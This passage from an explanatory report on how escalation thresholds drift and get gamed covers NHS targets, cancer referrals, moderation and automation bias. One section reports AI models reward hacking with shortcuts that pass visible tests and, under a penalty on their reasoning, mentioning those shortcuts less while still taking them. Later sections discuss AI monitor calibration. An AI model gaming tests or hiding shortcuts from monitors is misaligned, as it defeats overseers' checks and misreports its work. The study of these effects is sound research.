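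Trusts also differed in which calls they classed as life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%. This classification was an escalation rule because it determined which patients got the fastest response. In some places, its quirks gave patients in urgent need a lower priority than less serious cases.

Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. Some kept patients in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering the building. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds to meet a limit on how long emergency patients could wait for admission. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients got through A&E within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey recalled doing so. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target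 covered. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

Auditors who spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood used these checks and the ambulance inquiry to put the share of organisations that gamed at between 7% and 33% in the studies they reviewed. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so these aren't national rates. The government had little reason to search hard for faults in results that made it look successful.

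An organisation can thus meet a target in very different ways, as Bevan and Hood's companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, points out. It may be doing well in every respect, or it may have neglected whatever nobody measures, as the eye hospital did. It may also have met the wording of the target while defeating its purpose, or falsified its records. Honest managers who see others rewarded for gaming may start gaming too, so the share of organisations that game can grow.

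Budgets can distort a referral route in a similar way. Staff in *Information and support to patients*, a study of a health system with a waiting-time guarantee, described hospital specialists who told patients to ask their GP to refer them for a test. A direct referral would have meant an invoice for the specialist's own unit. The patient and an already busy GP then needed an extra appointment for a decision the specialist had already made.

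### The 28-day cancer standard

A target can also mislead when nobody has done anything wrong. Since October 2021, the NHS in England has aimed to tell at least 75% of patients within 28 days of an urgent referral whether they have cancer. Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway* (2025) reports that between April and June 2024, 75.1% of people without cancer were told in time, but only 52.3% of people with cancer were.

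Only about 6% of urgent referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis, so the overall on-time figure, 73.6% in this analysis, mostly reflects all-clears. Of every 1,000 patients, about 60 have cancer and 940 do not. To reach the 75% target, hospitals would have to give 14 more patients their result in time. The target counts every patient equally, so hospitals could meet it with 14 more on-time all-clears, which would raise the on-time share of all-clears by about 1.5 percentage points, or with 14 more on-time cancer diagnoses, which would raise the on-time share of cancer diagnoses by about 23 points.

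All-clears are usually easier to speed up. A single test may be enough to rule cancer out, while confirming and locating it can take several, each with its own appointment and report. That explains why there is a gap, but the gap has also widened since late 2021, when the figures were 71.9% for all-clears and 57.3% for cancer diagnoses. The all-clear figure has since risen and the cancer figure has fallen. Hospitals may have concentrated on the quick results because the target rewarded them, or they may have had too few scanners and specialists for the complicated cases. The figures show that easy cases raise overall performance against the target, but they fit either explanation and don't prove manipulation.

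Gunn and Lowes report in *Just half of urgently referred cancer patients are being diagnosed on time* (2025) that the NHS met the 75% target in almost every month from the start of 2024. Yet only 53.3% of patients with cancer were told on time between May and July 2025. The NHS has begun to publish separate figures for patients with cancer and patients given the all-clear, and it planned to raise the overall target to 80% by March 2026. Hospitals could reach 80% without improving the figure for cancer patients if they gave about 82% of all-clears on time.

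### A target for sending referrals back

In March 2026 the government introduced a target that directly affects an escalation threshold. The target, part of a new framework for local health services, is a "diversion rate of at least 25%" in at least ten busy specialties by March 2027, according to Pulse's *Government sets target for one in four GP referrals to be ‘diverted’*. A request is diverted when the hospital returns it to the GP with advice that is expected to replace a referral. Hospital teams can make this choice through the single point of access.

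Amanda Doyle of NHS England told its board that "GPs' clinical decision to refer is unchanged" and that the changes concern how hospitals triage referrals, Pulse's *NHS England forced to address public concerns* reported. In April she denied that there was a national target for diversion, which is hard to reconcile with the framework unless its "aim" does not count as a target. Her assurance that the clinical threshold had not changed can be true without answering the objection, because a patient has to pass two thresholds, the GP's and the hospital's. GPs may refer the same patients as before while hospital teams, with a percentage to divert, accept fewer.

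The government argues that diversion is good for patients. Health minister Stephen Kinnock told Parliament that GPs had dealt with 1.3 million cases that would otherwise have gone to hospital, and that patients get an answer in about 48 hours. His opponent Luke Evans, a GP, objected that waiting lists will look shorter while patients wait elsewhere. Nobody can observe what would have happened in those 1.3 million cases without the advice, and some GPs may have asked for advice about patients they would never have referred.

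The same uncertainty makes the target easy to game. A specialty that receives 1,000 requests and returns 150 of them (15%) could reach 25% by returning another 100. It could also reach 25% if GPs sent an extra 134 trivial requests and it returned them all, which would keep no extra patients out of hospital. One GP who commented on Pulse's report joked about doing this by referring every slightly low vitamin D result to rheumatology.

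Pressure from above may also discourage GPs from referring. In interviews for *Cancer suspicion in general practice, urgent referral, and time to diagnosis*, some GPs said that messages about stretched budgets and high referral rates made them hesitate to refer. The deadline for the diversion target is still months away, and there is no evidence yet that anyone has gamed it. The most useful check would be to follow the diverted patients and count how many are referred again by a GP within six months, and how many turn out to have a serious disease.

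### A training penalty on written reasoning

AI systems can also develop behavior during training that looks much like gaming. Developers train language models by reinforcement learning, which scores their outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. A model may learn a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the visible tests but doesn't solve the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble.

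*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, the model's reasoning mentioned hacking 61% less often, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

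If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have shown an improvement, much as Instagram's filter would have found fewer banned tags after users respelled them. Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could no longer act on the reasoning and mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although the run was small and Google did not use it for any released model.

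The share of shortcuts that a model leaves unmentioned can rise even if the model never planned to hide anything. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 89 of them. A training penalty then halves the frequency of the shortcuts it mentions and doesn't affect the other 11. This leaves 44.5 mentioned shortcuts for every 11 unmentioned ones, so the unmentioned share rises from 11% to 20%. After a second such step it is 33%, and with further steps most of the remaining shortcuts would be unmentioned.

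Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this kind of selection into an equation that biologists use for evolution, the Price equation. Give each output a trait score *s*, and let *ω* be the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. If each output keeps the same trait score, the average level of the trait changes by

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

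The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to gain probability and negative if they tend to lose it. For the shortcuts above, let *s* be 1 for a silent shortcut and 0 for an open one. When *ω* is scaled to average 1, it is about 1.80 for silent shortcuts and 0.90 for open ones. The covariance is then 0.088, which equals the rise in the silent share from 0.11 to 0.198.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation in a simulation with 8,192 possible pairs of prompts and answers. The reward depended only on answer quality, but a trait that tended to accompany good answers became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad answers became rarer. The equation also closely tracked how much a small language model came to follow a user's wrong hints in arithmetic problems, although the reward depended only on correct answers. A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself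 or serving any goal the model has. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Selection without intent is enough to explain Google's figures, but the figures can't rule out that a more capable model would conceal shortcuts deliberately, and a monitor couldn't tell the two apart. The problem also isn't limited to accidental penalties. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which reinforcement learning made models rely more on hints in their prompts without a proportional increase in how often they disclosed it.

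However, a penalty can reduce cheating instead of teaching a model to hide it. *hacktrace* (2026) trained a model on programming problems in a set-up that reliably taught it to cheat. The reward was *R* − *λψ*, where *R* is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, *ψ* is a detector's score for cheating between 0 and 1, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Cheats made up 82% to 91% of the passing solutions with no penalty, and 1% to 5% with *λ* at 2 or 10.

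Weak penalties did not suppress the cheating, perhaps because the formula still rewarded a detected cheat more than an honest failure. If *λ* is 0.5, a successful cheat earns 0.5 even when the detector is certain about it, while an honest failure earns nothing. A separate language model judged which solutions were cheats, so the result probably doesn't only reflect the trained model learning to fool the detector, although the judge might miss some of the same cheats. The penalty also had a different target. Google's model could drop the incriminating words and keep the shortcut, whereas the detector in *hacktrace* had learned from labelled examples of the cheating itself.

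### Defences and what they cost

Adding measures helps most when each one tracks something that gaming would harm. The eye hospital could not have hidden its delayed follow-ups if the government had also tracked how long existing patients waited. A diversion rate needs to be paired with a count of repeat referrals, and a monitor that reads an AI model's reasoning needs to be paired with one that checks only the model's actions. But every measure takes staff time to collect, and each one can become a target itself. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion if important parts of the work remain unmeasured.

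Reporting true cases separately, as the NHS now does for cancer, keeps good results on easy cases from hiding poor results on true ones, but the separate figure is based on far fewer cases. A hospital with 1,000 urgent referrals a month will have about 60 patients with cancer. If it diagnoses half of them on time on average, chance will often move the monthly figure up or down by ten points or more. A yearly figure would be steadier but would reveal a problem much later. For a monitor of AI agents, where harmful actions may number 20 in 100,000, a reliable figure could take even longer, and someone has to find those actions first.

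Undisclosed audits are harder to prepare for than published targets. An organisation can announce that it audits and keep secret only which cases it will check, so honest users and doctors still know the rules. If a GP practice exaggerates one urgent letter in ten, comparing 20 random letters with the patients' notes has an 88% chance of finding at least one exaggerated letter. If it exaggerates one in a hundred, the chance is only 18%, and a reliable check would take far more of an expert's time. Frequent secret checks may also make staff feel distrusted, which is a problem in a system that depends on doctors and moderators volunteering their doubts.

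With AI systems, developers also have to keep the audit out of training. A team that discovers silent shortcuts with a hidden test will be tempted to penalize the model during training for failing that test. That may remove the shortcuts, as it largely did in *hacktrace*, but a good score on the test will no longer be independent evidence that they are gone. The team then needs another test that is kept out of training, and it has to leave some of the failures found by that test uncorrected until it can address their cause in another way.

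## How escalation thresholds drift

An escalation rate can also change when nobody is gaming the rule. Suppose a first tier used to escalate 6% of its cases and now escalates 9%. Its managers may have lowered the threshold on purpose, or more of the incoming cases may be serious. The reviewers may have started to judge the same cases more harshly, or the classifier, blood test or other instrument that scores the cases may have changed. All four causes produce the same rise, though a deliberate change isn't drift. An organisation that can't tell them apart may hire more staff when it should repair a classifier.

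| Cause | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate rule change | The date of the decision, a step in the rate at that date, and old cases sorted again under the new rule |
| Changed mix of cases | The share of each type of case, and an escalation rate within each type that stays steady |
| Changed reviewer standard | Old cases mixed unannounced into today's queue, which reviewers now judge differently |
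| Changed instrument | The old and new versions run on the same cases |

Claude Code users went from accepting 93% of approval prompts to accepting 97%. This may have happened because the agent proposed fewer bad commands, users became less careful, or the software started asking about different things. Giving today's users some of the old prompts would show whether their standard had changed.

### Urgent cancer referrals in England

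The longest public record of a moving threshold comes from English GPs' urgent referrals for suspected cancer. *Cancer detection via primary care urgent referral in England 2009/10 to 2018/19* (Round, Ashworth and colleagues, 2021) reports 903,011 of these referrals in 2009/10 and 2,245,524 in 2018/19. The conversion rate, the share of referrals that led to a cancer diagnosis, fell from 10.8% to 7.3%, while the detection rate, the share of cancers found through urgent referral, rose from 41% to 52%.

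Both trends continued. For the year to March 2023, NHS England puts conversion at 6.0% and detection at 55.6%, although its detection series starts at 42.3% in 2009/10 and so doesn't exactly match the other series. NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Time Statistics* (2025) use a slightly different measure, by which 6% of the 308,636 patients in July 2025 had cancer. That share had stayed roughly level since April 2021, while the monthly number of patients grew by almost half. By mid-2026 the NHS was carrying out nearly 3.4 million cancer checks a year, according to NHS England's *Cancer patients rate NHS care highly as record numbers checked and treated*.

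A changed mix of cancer types explains very little of the fall in conversion. About 16% of urgent referrals for suspected urological cancer find one, compared with 3% for bowel cancer, so a shift toward bowel referrals would lower the national rate even if GPs treated every patient as before. But Smith, Sansom and colleagues (2021), in *Trends and variation in urgent referrals for suspected cancer 2009/2010–2019/2020*, found that conversion fell in all 11 referral types they examined. Their figures allow a rough check. If each type had kept its 2009/10 conversion rate, the change in mix would have lowered the average from 8.8% to 8.6%. The actual average fell to 5.8%. (These averages are below the national rates partly because each type generally counts only its own kind of cancer.)

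The mix of patients within each type could still have changed. Between 2013 and 2016, for example, public campaigns urged people to look out for blood in their urine, and both GP visits and urgent referrals rose significantly. Some of those patients would previously have stayed at home, so GPs could have referred more people without lowering their threshold.

NICE made the only deliberate change of threshold in this period in 2015, when it lowered the threshold from 5% to 3% in a guideline that also added more non-specific symptoms. The guideline probably didn't cause most of the growth in referrals, because they didn't rise faster overall afterwards. They grew by 14% in the year before the guideline and 11% in the year it appeared, then by 8%, 5% and 15%. About three-quarters of the fall in conversion had already happened by 2014/15.

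### One cancer for every 20 extra referrals

In 2018/19, GPs made about 1.34 million more urgent referrals than in 2009/10, and those referrals led to 66,172 more cancer diagnoses. That is about one extra diagnosis for every 20 extra referrals (4.9%).

But the number of cancers in the records also rose by 34%, from 234,138 to 313,525. GPs with the same threshold and skill as before would have found about a third more cancers, and probably made about a third more referrals. That accounts for about 33,000 of the extra cancers and 306,000 of the extra referrals. The other 33,000 extra cancers came from just over a million referrals, a yield of 3.2%. The last column of the table shows the same adjustment for the years before and after the guideline.

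| Period | Extra referrals | Extra cancers found | Yield | Yield after adjusting for more recorded cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009/10 to 2014/15 | 642,756 | 28,877 | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| 2014/15 to 2018/19 | 699,757 | 37,295 | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Whole period | 1,342,513 | 66,172 | 4.9% | 3.2% |

The adjustment assumes that the number of patients with harmless symptoms grew at the same rate as the number with cancer. If the number with harmless symptoms had not grown, the yield for the whole period would be 2.5%.

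Burton and colleagues compared practices and predicted a yield of only 2% if every practice referred as readily as the highest fifth. The unadjusted national figure is more than twice as high, but most of the gap comes from the growth in recorded cancers, which a comparison between practices in the same years leaves out. The rest may depend on which GPs changed their referral habits. In the same model, extra referrals by the more reluctant practices yielded between 3% and 4%, and there are signs that such practices caught up. In 2009/10, practices with the oldest GPs had a detection rate seven percentage points below practices with the youngest. By 2018/19 the difference was three points, and Round and colleagues suggest this narrowing may reflect the spread of national guidance.

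GPs also gained better tests. In 2011, guidance introduced a blood test for women with possible ovarian cancer, and in 2017 it recommended a stool test for some patients with bowel symptoms. A better test can raise the yield at any threshold, and the comparison between practices could not include tests that came later.

It is less clear why recorded cancers rose so much. The *National cancer plan technical annex* shows that cancer rates at a given age have been fairly flat for ten years among people aged 50 and over, so a larger and older population is probably a major reason. Better record-keeping may be another. The database behind these figures missed about a fifth of patients with bowel, lung or ovarian cancer between 2009 and 2013, and if it later missed fewer, part of the rise comes from more complete records. For skin cancer, Smith and colleagues also suggest that doctors have become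 more willing to take biopsies and to call what they find malignant. These diagnoses count toward the yield even if they don't help the patient.

The falling conversion rate looks mostly like the expected result of a lower threshold rather than a sign that referral was getting worse. Detection rose as conversion fell, and the adjusted yield stayed at or slightly above NICE's new 3% threshold. But most of the shift came before NICE changed its advice. GPs' extra referrals were already yielding about 3% when the official threshold was 5%, so the new guideline seems partly to have followed what GPs were already doing. By the strict definition, that earlier change was drift because nobody had decided on it, though it probably benefited patients.

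The figures for lung cancer are harder to explain. Between the years ending in March 2010 and March 2023, conversion for suspected lung cancer fell from 26.4% to 12.7%, and detection fell from 36.4% to 28.0%. A lower threshold can't by itself reduce the share of cancers caught. GPs may have become worse at selecting these patients, but Smith and colleagues mention another possibility, that in some areas patients with an abnormal chest X-ray now go straight to a cancer clinic without an urgent GP referral. These patients reach a specialist quickly but don't count toward the detection rate.

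The national average also does not show the gap that opened between rich and poor areas. From 2016/17 onward, practices serving the most deprived populations had a detection rate four points lower than those serving the least deprived, after Round and colleagues adjusted for other differences. They found no significant gap in earlier years.

The national counts can't show whether GPs have become more cautious or their patients now come in with different symptoms. Researchers could measure how far GPs' own standards have moved by giving them the same written descriptions of patients every few years and asking whom they would refer.

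### Meta's change of January 2025

Content moderation thresholds can also change deliberately. In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would search on their own mainly for illegal material and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and would generally wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. It also said it would raise the confidence level required to remove a post. Meta said it made these changes because it had been taking down too many harmless posts.

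Suppose a classifier removes 800 of 1,000 violations along with 200 harmless posts. After the platform raises the threshold for removal, it removes 500 violations and 50 harmless posts. Mistaken removals fall by 75%, and the share of removals that are correct rises from 80% to 91%, but the number of violations still online rises from 200 to 500. A company that published only its mistaken removals would appear to have improved, and one that published only its total removals might appear to have fewer violations to deal with.

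When moderators wait for reports, the mix of cases they see changes as well as the threshold. A cruel post about a classmate may be reported within minutes if the classmate sees it. The same post may go unreported in a private group whose members all enjoy the joke. Moderators would then see fewer posts from such groups, however common they were, and might come to think of them as rare.

### Judging rare cases

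Reviewers' standards can shift simply because bad cases become less common. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, these students were calling some dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The judgments of students who kept seeing equal numbers from each end did not change.

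In later versions of the experiment, the effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered $10 prizes for consistency. It reversed when blue dots became more common. The effect also appeared in less trivial judgments. As threatening faces became rare, students found more neutral faces threatening. People acting as an ethics committee rejected more ambiguous research proposals once clearly unethical ones had become rare. Similarly, if a platform got better at blocking threats before publication, its moderators might begin to treat merely rude posts as threats, so their count of threats would not reflect the improvement.

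Research on searching for rare targets has found nearly the opposite. In these experiments, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner introduced to visual search research in 2005, people say whether a cluttered picture contains a particular object. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making the target rare can by itself raise the share that searchers miss from 10% to 30–40% or more. Searchers demand stronger evidence before they say yes, and they give up sooner. They may also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most missed rare targets to mind wandering.

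The first effect produces more false alarms and the second produces more misses. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, produced both effects with the same task. They analysed 51 people who judged coloured dots twice, once with feedback on whether each answer was right and once without. In both rounds the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they didn't.

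When bad cases become rarer, more of a reviewer's mistakes are false alarms, even if their accuracy stays the same. Suppose a reviewer judges 80% of bad cases and 80% of harmless cases correctly. If 100 of 200 cases are bad, the reviewer makes 20 misses and 20 false alarms. If only 20 are bad, the reviewer makes four misses and 36 false alarms. A reviewer who hears about every mistake will then notice mainly false alarms and become more reluctant to flag cases. A reviewer who gets no feedback notices only that they keep clearing cases, and may start to wonder whether they are overlooking something.

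People who already know that targets are rare can become stricter even without feedback. A concept also has more room to widen when its standard is vague, as with "unethical" compared with "gun".

The search effect has held up better among medical staff. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 21 professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, and 25 novices to pick out abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% partway through. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's standard changed significantly. The professionals who began without feedback were reluctant from the start, perhaps because such cells are uncommon in their daily work.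 Even 20% is far above the rate in breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

None of these experiments tested content moderators. Moderation is more like the ethics committee task than the blood cell task, because moderators judge one post at a time against a standard open to interpretation. If they rarely learn whether they were right, widening is the more likely danger. By contrast, someone checking scans for a tumour they know is rare is more likely to miss some.

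Tiered review also gives first reviewers lopsided feedback, since they may hear about their false alarms but seldom about bad cases they closed. If the explanation by Lyu, Levari and colleagues is right, this should push first reviewers toward escalating too little. English GPs received many letters saying their patients did not have cancer, yet they referred more people every year, so guidance, campaigns and fear of missing a cancer can evidently outweigh that pressure.

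One remedy is to insert extra bad cases and tell reviewers how they did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve searches for rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only short bursts with many targets and full feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. The bursts seem to work by making people expect more targets, so a team that uses them in effect lowers its threshold and needs staff to handle the extra escalations.

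### A new monitor at the old threshold

Developers may replace an AI monitor several times a year. A score of 0.7 from one version may not mean the same as 0.7 from the next, even if both rank actions from safest to most dangerous in almost the same order. Retraining the monitor can shift its scores, and so can a small change to its instructions if it is a language model. If the scores shift and the team keeps the cut-off at 0.7, the effective threshold moves.

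Before using a new version, the team can detect the change by testing it on a fixed reference set of stored cases with agreed answers. Suppose the set contains 200 harmful and 800 harmless actions by AI agents, and the results are as follows.

| Monitor | Cut-off | Harmful actions flagged, of 200 | Harmless actions flagged, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.70 | 180 | 8 |
| New version | 0.70 | 150 | 4 |
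| New version | 0.58 | 184 | 8 |

At the old cut-off of 0.70, the new monitor catches 75% of harmful actions instead of 90%, because its scores have shifted downward and not because it is a worse monitor. At a cut-off of 0.58, it catches slightly more than the old one did for the same number of false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, leaving the cut-off at 0.70 would reduce daily flags from about 1,000 to about 500 and raise missed harmful actions from two to five. Reviewers would notice only that their queue had shrunk, which would also happen if the agents had become safer.

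Eight false alarms are too few to set a cut-off precisely. With 800 harmless actions, a measured rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 2%, or 400 to 2,000 flags a day. The team can narrow this range by running both versions on, say, 50,000 recent actions and finding the cut-off at which the new version flags as many as the old one. They don't have to label these actions first, because nearly all of them are harmless. They still need the labelled set to check how many harmful actions each version catches.

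A reference set can miss problems that arise when the agent is replaced. A new agent might write one long script where the old one ran ten separate commands, and the monitor might be much worse at reading scripts. If the reference set contains only the old agent's commands, the monitor's results on it won't change. A change in the escalation rate without a change in these results suggests a new mix of cases, but the team still can't tell whether the monitor can handle them. The team therefore needs to add examples from each new agent and keep the original cases as a separate group so that results remain comparable over the years. Like any hidden test, the whole set also has to stay out of the monitor's training data.

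The same method works for human reviewers. A platform could mix 50 old posts into each month's queue without marking them. If moderators used to escalate 20 of the 50 and now escalate 30, their standard has probably changed, whether because violations became rarer or because the moderators lost skill after relying on AI. Borderline posts are the most useful, because students' answers in the dot experiments shifted mainly in the middle of the range. A set of obvious threats and holiday photographs would miss a similar shift among moderators.

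The agreed answers can drift too. If harmful actions become rare, the people who label new examples may start counting milder ones as harmful, and the reference set will then shift with the standard it is supposed to check. Keeping the original labels, with a written reason for each, lets a later team relabel some of the old cases and compare. Where the rule itself has changed, as NICE's did in 2015, each case needs one answer under the old rule and one under the new, so that the team can see how much of a change in the escalation rate came from the new rule rather than from drift.

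## How automation bias sets in

In the experiments on rare cases, people judged dots and blood cells unaided. Reviewers in a tiered system usually see cases that a classifier has already scored or marked in part as suspicious. Automation bias is the acceptance of a machine's output, or the absence of a flag, in place of one's own check. It can cause errors of commission, in which a reviewer acts on a wrong flag, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because software marked a harmless shadow, and errors of omission, such as missing a tumour because the software didn't mark it.

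Automation bias can cause omissions only where people still look at unflagged cases, or at the unflagged parts of a case, and the organisation relies on them to find problems the machine did not flag.

### Experiments with pilots

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared 80 student volunteers flying a simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the volunteers who had its help did worse than those who relied on flight instruments alone. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the response rate of the group with the computer was far lower.

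Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of computerised aircraft through similar scenarios, and some made the same errors as the students, who had less training and nothing at stake in a simulator. Afterward, pilots also tended to remember seeing warning signs that they expected but that had not been there. Reviewers' own accounts are therefore a poor way to find out whether they checked a case.

### Why people stop checking

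Checking a monitor's work takes effort, and most of that effort seems wasted when the monitor is good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are bad, and a monitor flags 90 of them along with 99 harmless ones. Only 10 of the other 9,811 cases are bad, about one in 1,000. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad cases unaided could find eight of those 10, for a total of 98 if they judge every flagged case correctly. If they read the unflagged cases quickly and find only four, the total is 94, and if they skip those cases it is 90. That is still more than the 80 they would catch without the monitor, so it isn't foolish to spend less time on unflagged cases. But the organisation loses some or all of the second check it pays for.

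People also learn to trust a machine from its record. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A run of correct answers is evidence that the next one will be correct, but it also leaves the user without recent practice at catching errors.

Attention is a third explanation. People who supervise a machine often have something else to do. Another interviewee, for example, scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Even someone who concentrates fully on a case may look mainly at the part the machine has marked.

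Finally, people may feel less responsible for a check that they share with a machine. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Each person may have left the checking to the other, or both may have trusted the computer.

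These explanations are hard to tell apart because they all predict more misses when the machine flags nothing. Alberdi (2009) objects even to the term "over-reliance", which can lead organisations to respond with training or new procedures that don't address every cause. For example, telling radiologists to pay more attention would not help one who studies a faint shadow carefully and, still in doubt, dismisses it because the machine didn't flag it.

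### Doctors given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known medical experiment on automation bias, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each image. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

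Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each drop is due to losing the help of a correct suggestion, because the baseline is performance with correct suggestions rather than unaided performance.

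The error rate was also artificial. At 12 errors in 40, the inexperienced readers would get about 62% of ratings right overall. With a system that was wrong 3% of the time, they would get about 78% right if they reacted to each error the same way. But they might react worse, because people trust a machine more when it is rarely wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong suggestion can sway even specialists, but we can't use it to predict how many patients that would harm.

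Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the software wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually independent expert could account for much of the difference.

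Both of those experiments concern errors of commission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. This comparison does have an unaided baseline, but the researchers deliberately chose many cases with AI errors, and ten readers are too few to give a precise figure.

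Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and their leading diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 84.9% and 90.5% for the others.

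These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it did not test whether doctors did worse with faulty advice than with no advice. It also did not include untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

Some of this may be ordinary deference that isn't specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Second readers in breast screening seem to follow first readers in much the same way.

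### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors who rely on a machine may also get worse at working without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced software to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

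In a before-and-after study, anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. For instance, once the centres had the software, doctors may have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients in the group without it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for factors in the records. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last. A stronger study would introduce the software at different centres in random order and compare those that had it with those still waiting.

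The possible loss has to be weighed against the benefit of the software when it is on. In two randomised trials, similar software raised the share of procedures that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If a centre saw similar gains and the whole six-point loss were real, it would still find adenomas in a larger share of its colonoscopies than before it adopted the software, as long as it used the software in more than about 30% to 40% of them. A centre that used it for everyone might not notice the loss until the system broke down. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients went on to get cancer.

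### Wikipedia edits on either side of a threshold

Volunteers on Wikipedia review one another's edits and undo, or revert, the damaging ones. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studies a tool that puts coloured flags beside recent edits in 23 language editions. A classifier scores each edit from 0 to 1, and the tool marks it as "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging if the score passes one of three thresholds.

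TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured the effect of flags by comparing edits that scored within 0.03 of each threshold. They allowed for the gradual rise in reverts as scores increase and measured the sudden jump at the threshold. If the threshold is 0.60, an edit that scores 0.601 is practically the same as one that scores 0.599, but only the first is flagged. Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would reveal little about the effect of the flags, because flagged edits are worse on average and moderators would revert more of them anyway. The method, called a regression discontinuity design, works as long as editors can't steer their scores to just below the threshold and nothing else changes at exactly the same score.

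The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia.

| Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
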